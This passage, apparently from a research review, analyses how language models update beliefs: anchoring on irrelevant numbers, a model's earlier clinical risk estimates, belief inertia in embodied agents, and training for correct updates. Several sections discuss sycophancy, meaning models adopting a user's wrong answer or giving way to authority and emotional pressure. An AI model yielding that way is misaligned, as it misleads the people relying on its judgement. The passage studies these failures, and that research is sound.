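More thinking did not reliably reduce the anchoring effect, but the models thought less than the experiment allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 used 118. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the limits and averaged roughly 1,300 to 1,600 tokens. The experiment therefore tested fairly short reasoning, and with only five anchoring scenarios, it could have missed a moderate benefit.

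It still contrasts with the default-rule conversations of Sadhu and colleagues, where thinking nearly removed Qwen3-32B's bias gap, perhaps because the model could write out the steps. An irrelevant number adds no steps to work through, and a model that doesn't identify it as irrelevant is unlikely to correct for it.

Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios. The average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). If the reduction is real, it counts against the simplest account of anchoring, in which every extra mention of a number increases its influence on the answer.

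Kraishan's experiment also included five scenarios designed to produce confirmation bias. All seven models moved in the opposite direction from people in these scenarios, with an average score of −0.139, although this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The same models anchored like people but did not show the human form of confirmation bias, so it would be a mistake to infer one bias from the other.

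A number in a management scenario is also a less clean test of anchoring than a number on a wheel, because readers normally assume that the writer had a reason to mention it. A model trained on human writing may likewise treat the number as relevant. An experimenter could check this by adding that a random number generator had produced the value. The problem is greater with long texts, which contain arguments as well as a position. Geng and colleagues found that reading can shift a model's opinions and even the tools it chooses, but the arguments, rather than anchoring, may explain the shift.

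### An earlier risk estimate in intensive care

In practice, a model's own earlier estimate is the value most likely to influence its later one. Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a mechanical ventilator. At up to four points in a patient's first 24 hours, the model read recent measurements and estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours.

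In the controlled experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the measurements fixed and gave Qwen3-8B a preceding risk estimate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising the preceding estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. The difference was 24.5 points in a separate group of patients, where the outcome was needing drugs to support blood pressure. The 26.2-point increase is 33% of the 80-point difference between the supplied estimates, close to the 36% from the wheel of fortune experiment.

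Some of this movement could be rational, because a medical risk estimate may carry information that a wheel of fortune doesn't. Suppose the current measurements on their own justify a risk of 50%. If an earlier estimate of 90% rests on separate and reliable information, such as a doctor's examination, it should multiply the odds by 9 and raise the risk to 90%. An earlier estimate of 10% on the same basis should lower the risk to 10%, so the answers should be 80 points apart. If the earlier estimate comes from the same measurements, or from a source no better than chance, the answers should be identical. Answers of 63% and 37%, about 26 points apart, would be right if the earlier estimate justified multiplying or dividing the odds by 1.7.

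Qwen3-8B's real earlier estimates probably deserved less weight than that. Given a case in which the patient soon needed a ventilator and one in which the patient didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the first only 54.5% of the time. Its Brier score of 0.281 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. In the controlled experiment, the supplied estimate carried no information, since every case appeared with all five values. But the model saw only one value at a time, so it couldn't have detected this.

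Zeng and Zhang also report that the average error, meaning the difference between the model's estimate and the outcome, was 0.588 when the supplied estimate was extreme and pointed the wrong way, and 0.326 when it pointed the right way. The gap of 0.262 follows directly from the 26.2-point shift. If the patient needs a ventilator, raising the estimate by 26 points reduces the error by 26 points, and if the patient does not, it adds 26 points. Any model that gave the earlier estimate this much weight would show the same gap, whether or not the weight was justified, so the figures show how much a misleading estimate can increase error but not whether the model gave it too much weight.

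The cases in which the model saw its own real assessment are better evidence of harm. Seeing the earlier assessment increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%, compared with estimating from the current measurements alone. The average error rose by 3.6 points. It also rose, by smaller amounts, in the seven other models tested. These models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently less affected.

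But anchoring may not be the main reason. The earlier assessment raised Qwen3-8B's estimates by 9.5 points on average, whereas a pull towards earlier estimates should normally raise some and lower others. If every estimate had risen by 9.5 points, and 31% of the cases had led to ventilation within a day, the average error would have risen by 3.6 points. The true share can't be above half, because half the cases come from patients who never needed a ventilator. A general drift towards higher risk could therefore explain much of the extra error.

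A further experiment suggests where such a drift might come from. Zeng and Zhang held the earlier assessment constant and changed the patient's breathing measurements instead. A strong worsening raised the estimated risk by 45.2 points, but a matching improvement lowered it by only 25.6. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since a risk of 30% has more room to rise than to fall. But even after Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the room available, the model responded more to moderate and strong worsening than to matching improvement.

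This imbalance was greatest where the model's earlier risk estimate was lowest, whereas an entrenched model would have discounted evidence of higher risk in patients it had rated as low-risk. The model also processed the evidence, since its estimates nearly always moved in the right direction, moved further for stronger changes, and moved by only 0.7 points on average when the new information repeated what it already had.

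### What an anchor does to a Martingale Score

Anchoring on one's own earlier estimate naturally leads to belief perseverance, not entrenchment. A model pulled towards its earlier estimate of 0.6 stays near 0.6. Anchoring can make a belief more extreme only if the anchor is more extreme than the belief.

Suppose a model starts with a belief of 0.6 on half its questions and 0.4 on the other half, and each belief moves a tenth of the way towards an anchor as the model reasons.

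| Anchor | 0.6 becomes | 0.4 becomes | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own first estimate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The model's own verdict, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| An irrelevant 0.9 on every question | 0.63 | 0.45 | −0.1 |

Anchoring produces the positive scores that He and colleagues found only if the anchor is a verdict. This could happen in a chain of thought, because a model that is 60% sure often writes "so the answer is probably yes" without giving a number. If the model later treats that sentence as a plain "yes", its belief will rise. But the anchor is then a conclusion that the model reached itself, and consistency pressure predicts the same result. Only anchoring can explain a pull towards an arbitrary number. That pull gives a negative score if the number is the same on every question, and a score of zero on average if the number varies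 randomly between questions with a mean equal to the belief.

The clinical result fits the first row best. With the measurements fixed, each 10-point rise in the supplied estimate raised the new estimate by about 3 points. A similar pull towards the model's own earlier estimate would slow its response to new evidence without making its estimates more extreme.

### Where the predictions differ

Three of the five possible explanations are biases: sycophancy, consistency pressure and anchoring. The other two don't require a bias. A model may start with hedged language and drop the hedge as it reasons, or it may fail to work out what the evidence implies.

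The table gives the effect each account predicts for six manipulations. "Agrees" and "disagrees" show whether the prediction matches the experiments so far. An account marked "disagrees" cannot explain that result alone, but it may still be right about another task.

| Manipulation | Sycophancy | Consistency pressure | Anchoring | Hedged openings | Failure to process evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
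| Hide the model's earlier answer | No change (disagrees) | Pull disappears (agrees) | Pull disappears (agrees) | No change (disagrees) | No change (disagrees) |
| Credit that answer to another model | No change (disagrees) | Pull disappears (agrees) | No change (disagrees) | No change (disagrees) | No change (disagrees) |
| Replace it with a wrong one | No pull (disagrees) | Pull towards the wrong answer (agrees) | Pull towards the wrong answer (agrees) | No pull (disagrees) | Wrong answer may survive (agrees) |
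| Insert an irrelevant number | No pull (disagrees) | No pull (disagrees) | Pull towards the number (agrees) | No pull (disagrees) | Errors in no fixed direction (disagrees) |
| Let the user state the opposite view | Pull towards the user (agrees) | Resistance, stronger once the model has answered (mixed) | Pull towards any answer the user names (agrees) | No prediction | Little response (disagrees) |
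| Start a fresh context | No change if the user's view is still there (untested) | Pull disappears (agrees) | Pull disappears if the value is gone (agrees) | Hedge returns (untested) | Errors remain (agrees) |

Kumaran and colleagues tested both hiding an answer and crediting it to another model. Gemma changed its own answer less often when that answer was visible, but seeing an answer credited to another model had no such effect. This counts against anchoring, since an anchor should influence the model whoever supplied it. However, the answers were the letters "a" and "b", and the question already contained both latitudes. A model that is unaffected by a letter credited to another model might still shift its estimate towards a number from that model.

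In one task, Gemma kept a planted wrong answer about a quarter of the time when it only had to pick an even number. In another, Qwen3-8B moved towards misleading risk estimates. Consistency pressure and anchoring both predict these results. Zeng and Zhang could separate the two explanations by presenting the same 90% estimate as the model's own, another hospital's, or one for a different patient.

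Islam and colleagues found that models often adopt a wrong answer when a user proposes it. Seeing its own earlier answer made Grok more resistant and Claude less resistant, so the evidence for consistency pressure is mixed. The same experiment is also evidence for anchoring, because a user who names a wrong answer puts it into the context. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model should give too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, and theirs overreacted only to disagreement. But the adviser in their experiment was another model, and sycophancy towards a user may work differently.

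Most of the evidence on fresh contexts comes from the clinical study. All eight models made smaller errors on average when they did not see their earlier assessment. But Qwen3-8B still ranked patients by risk barely better than chance, so removing the earlier assessment left most of its errors in place.

None of these experiments used the forecasting questions or Reddit posts on which He and colleagues measured entrenchment. The table therefore shows which mechanisms can operate in language models, but not which produced the positive Martingale Scores. To find out, an experimenter could stop each chain of thought after its first paragraph and let the model continue under three conditions: with the paragraph presented as its own, with the paragraph credited to another writer of equal accuracy, and without the paragraph. If the slope stayed the same in all three, neither consistency pressure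 nor anchoring on the opening could be the main cause.

The three accounts can also be true together, and a single experiment could measure how much each contributes. Suppose a model estimates a quantity at 40 when it sees no other value. The experimenter then adds the value 70 with different labels. If the estimate rises to 44 when the label is "random draw", anchoring accounts for 4 points. If it rises to 50 when the user proposes 70, sycophancy can explain at most the 6 points above 44. If it rises to 55 when 70 appears as the model's own earlier answer, consistency pressure can explain at most the 11 points above 44. These are upper limits because a user's guess or the model's earlier work may contain real information.

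### Warnings in the prompt

Comparing remedies is another test, though a less precise one than removing a single sentence from the context. If a remedy aimed at one cause works much better than the alternatives, that cause becomes more plausible.

Zeng and Zhang tested two prompts meant to reduce the influence of a model's earlier assessments. One told the model to assess the current evidence before considering its previous assessment, and the other warned that the previous assessment could be wrong or outdated. The prompts reduced the influence by 1.4 and 1.3 points, respectively. The first left the average error about the same, and the second increased it by 0.4 points. If the influence had caused most of the errors, reducing it should have lowered the average error, but these reductions may have been too small to make a difference, since the earlier assessment changed estimates by 14.9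 points on average.

They then tried a fixed rule that accepted an estimate influenced by the earlier assessment only if the patient's breathing measurements had clearly changed in the same direction, and otherwise used the estimate made without that assessment. The rule rejected the influenced estimate in 94% of cases. The resulting estimates were still no more accurate on average than those from a fresh context, which suggests that the earlier assessments contained little useful information.

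### Checking beliefs in embodied agents

Embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment, can go wrong by ignoring what they observe. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in text-based household simulations that look at a table, are told that a knife is on it, and keep searching for a knife. The paper calls the underlying problem belief inertia.

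To measure an agent's belief, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether a key was in a box. They took the model's preference for "yes" over "no" and subtracted its preference without any history. They measured this in 100 cases where the agent had ignored an observation. Before the agent acted, its belief was close to neutral. After it acted, but before it received the observation, its belief strongly favored the wrong outcome. The observation then shifted the belief only slightly, and on average the belief remained wrong.

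Wang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent had ignored the evidence, so we would expect to find a persistent false belief in them. The more useful finding is that the agent had no firm view until it acted, so the error started with its expectation about its own action, not with a long-held belief. Sycophancy is a poor explanation because the instructions contain no opinion about where the knife is.

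Adding a correct description of the environment to the history corrected the agents' beliefs and raised their success rates. The agents could therefore act on the right information when it was stated plainly, but this doesn't explain why they had missed it. They may have given the observation too little weight or failed to work out what it implied for the task.

In Wang and colleagues' remedy, the agent writes down the outcome it expects, compares it with what it observes, and updates a short description of the environment. Adding these instructions raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points across three simulated environments. Two small Qwen models trained to follow the procedure gained an average of 10.4 points.

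The gain doesn't seem to come from longer reasoning. On new tasks in one environment, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded 49.8% of the time with the procedure, 47.6% with an ordinary prompt, and 46.3% when it instead reflected on its work several times, even though the repeated reflection used more tokens than the procedure. Asking a model to reconsider may not help if it starts from the same false belief, whereas comparing that belief directly with the observation makes the conflict obvious.

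But the procedure also replaces the agent's long history with its short description, which cut the tokens used per task by about a quarter in one comparison. Having less earlier text would reduce consistency pressure and anchoring. It would also make the latest observation easier to find, which would help a model that struggles to process evidence. An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the full history alongside the written comparison. The model's expectation may also be influenced by the new observation, since the paper's formula includes that observation in the input when the model writes down what it expected to see.

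### Training models to update correctly

Researchers can train a model directly on good updates instead of targeting a particular bias. *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian reasoner. Success with this method shows that the model is capable of better updating and that its earlier training hadn't brought this out. It doesn't show what had gone wrong, because copying correct updates would improve both a model that defended its own answers and one that ignored half the evidence.

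*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more diagnostic detail because it separates three kinds of failure. In one of its two tasks, adapted from Wason's number game, the model sees number triples labeled "yes" or "no" and must list every rule that still fits. In the other, it reads measurements from an electrical circuit and must list every fault that could explain them. Software works out the correct list at each turn.

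In a "failed stay", the model gives the wrong list after redundant evidence, which should change nothing. In a "failed update", it gives the wrong list after a correction to earlier evidence. In a "failed isolation", it gives the right list without irrelevant material but the wrong one when the prompt adds praise for its current answer, an appeal to authority or emotional pressure. Of these additions, appeals to authority caused the most failures.

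The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct lists, with partial credit for overlap:

reward = number of hypotheses in both lists / number of hypotheses in either list

If the correct list contains A, B and C and the model gives B, C and D, the lists share two of the four distinct hypotheses, so the reward is 0.5. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a model from Alibaba, before and after this training. It also includes results with a prompt that explains how to track the evidence.

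| Test | Untrained | With prompt | Trained on number rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules: failed stay | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Number rules: failed update | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Number rules: failed isolation | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Circuits: failed stay | 43.2% | 47.4% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Circuits: failed update | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
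| Circuits: failed isolation | 95.4% | 81.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

Failure rates fell by an average of 70.9% across both trained models. The absolute rates are higher than the models' error rates on single runs because a test counts as failed if the model makes the error in any of several repeated runs. For example, a model that makes the error in 20% of runs would fail 67% of tests if each test were run five times.

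The untrained models' results count against a simple preference for earlier answers. A model with such a preference should do well when nothing changes and badly after a correction. Qwen3.5-9B did somewhat worse after corrections (the update tests), but it also failed nearly half the tests in which it only had to keep the right list (the stay tests). The older Qwen2.5-7B failed 98% of the update tests and 99% of the stay tests. It apparently couldn't do the task, so a failure to process evidence can explain its results without any bias.

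The isolation tests are closer to a test of bias, because the model has already shown it can find the right list without the irrelevant material. Training reduced these failures too, although the training examples contained no praise, authority or pressure. This suggests that a model is easier to mislead when unsure how to use the evidence, and that some apparent sycophancy may disappear as the model gets better at the task. The training may also have taught the model to ignore everything except the labelled evidence, which would work well in these tasks but badly in a conversation where the user knows something relevant.

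The training covered both turns where nothing changed and turns with corrections, so we can't tell from the gains which skill the model had lacked. An experimenter could train a copy of the model only on turns where nothing changed, then test it on corrections. It would get worse at corrections if it had merely learned to repeat its previous list. If it got better at them, the original model probably had trouble working out which hypotheses fit the evidence.
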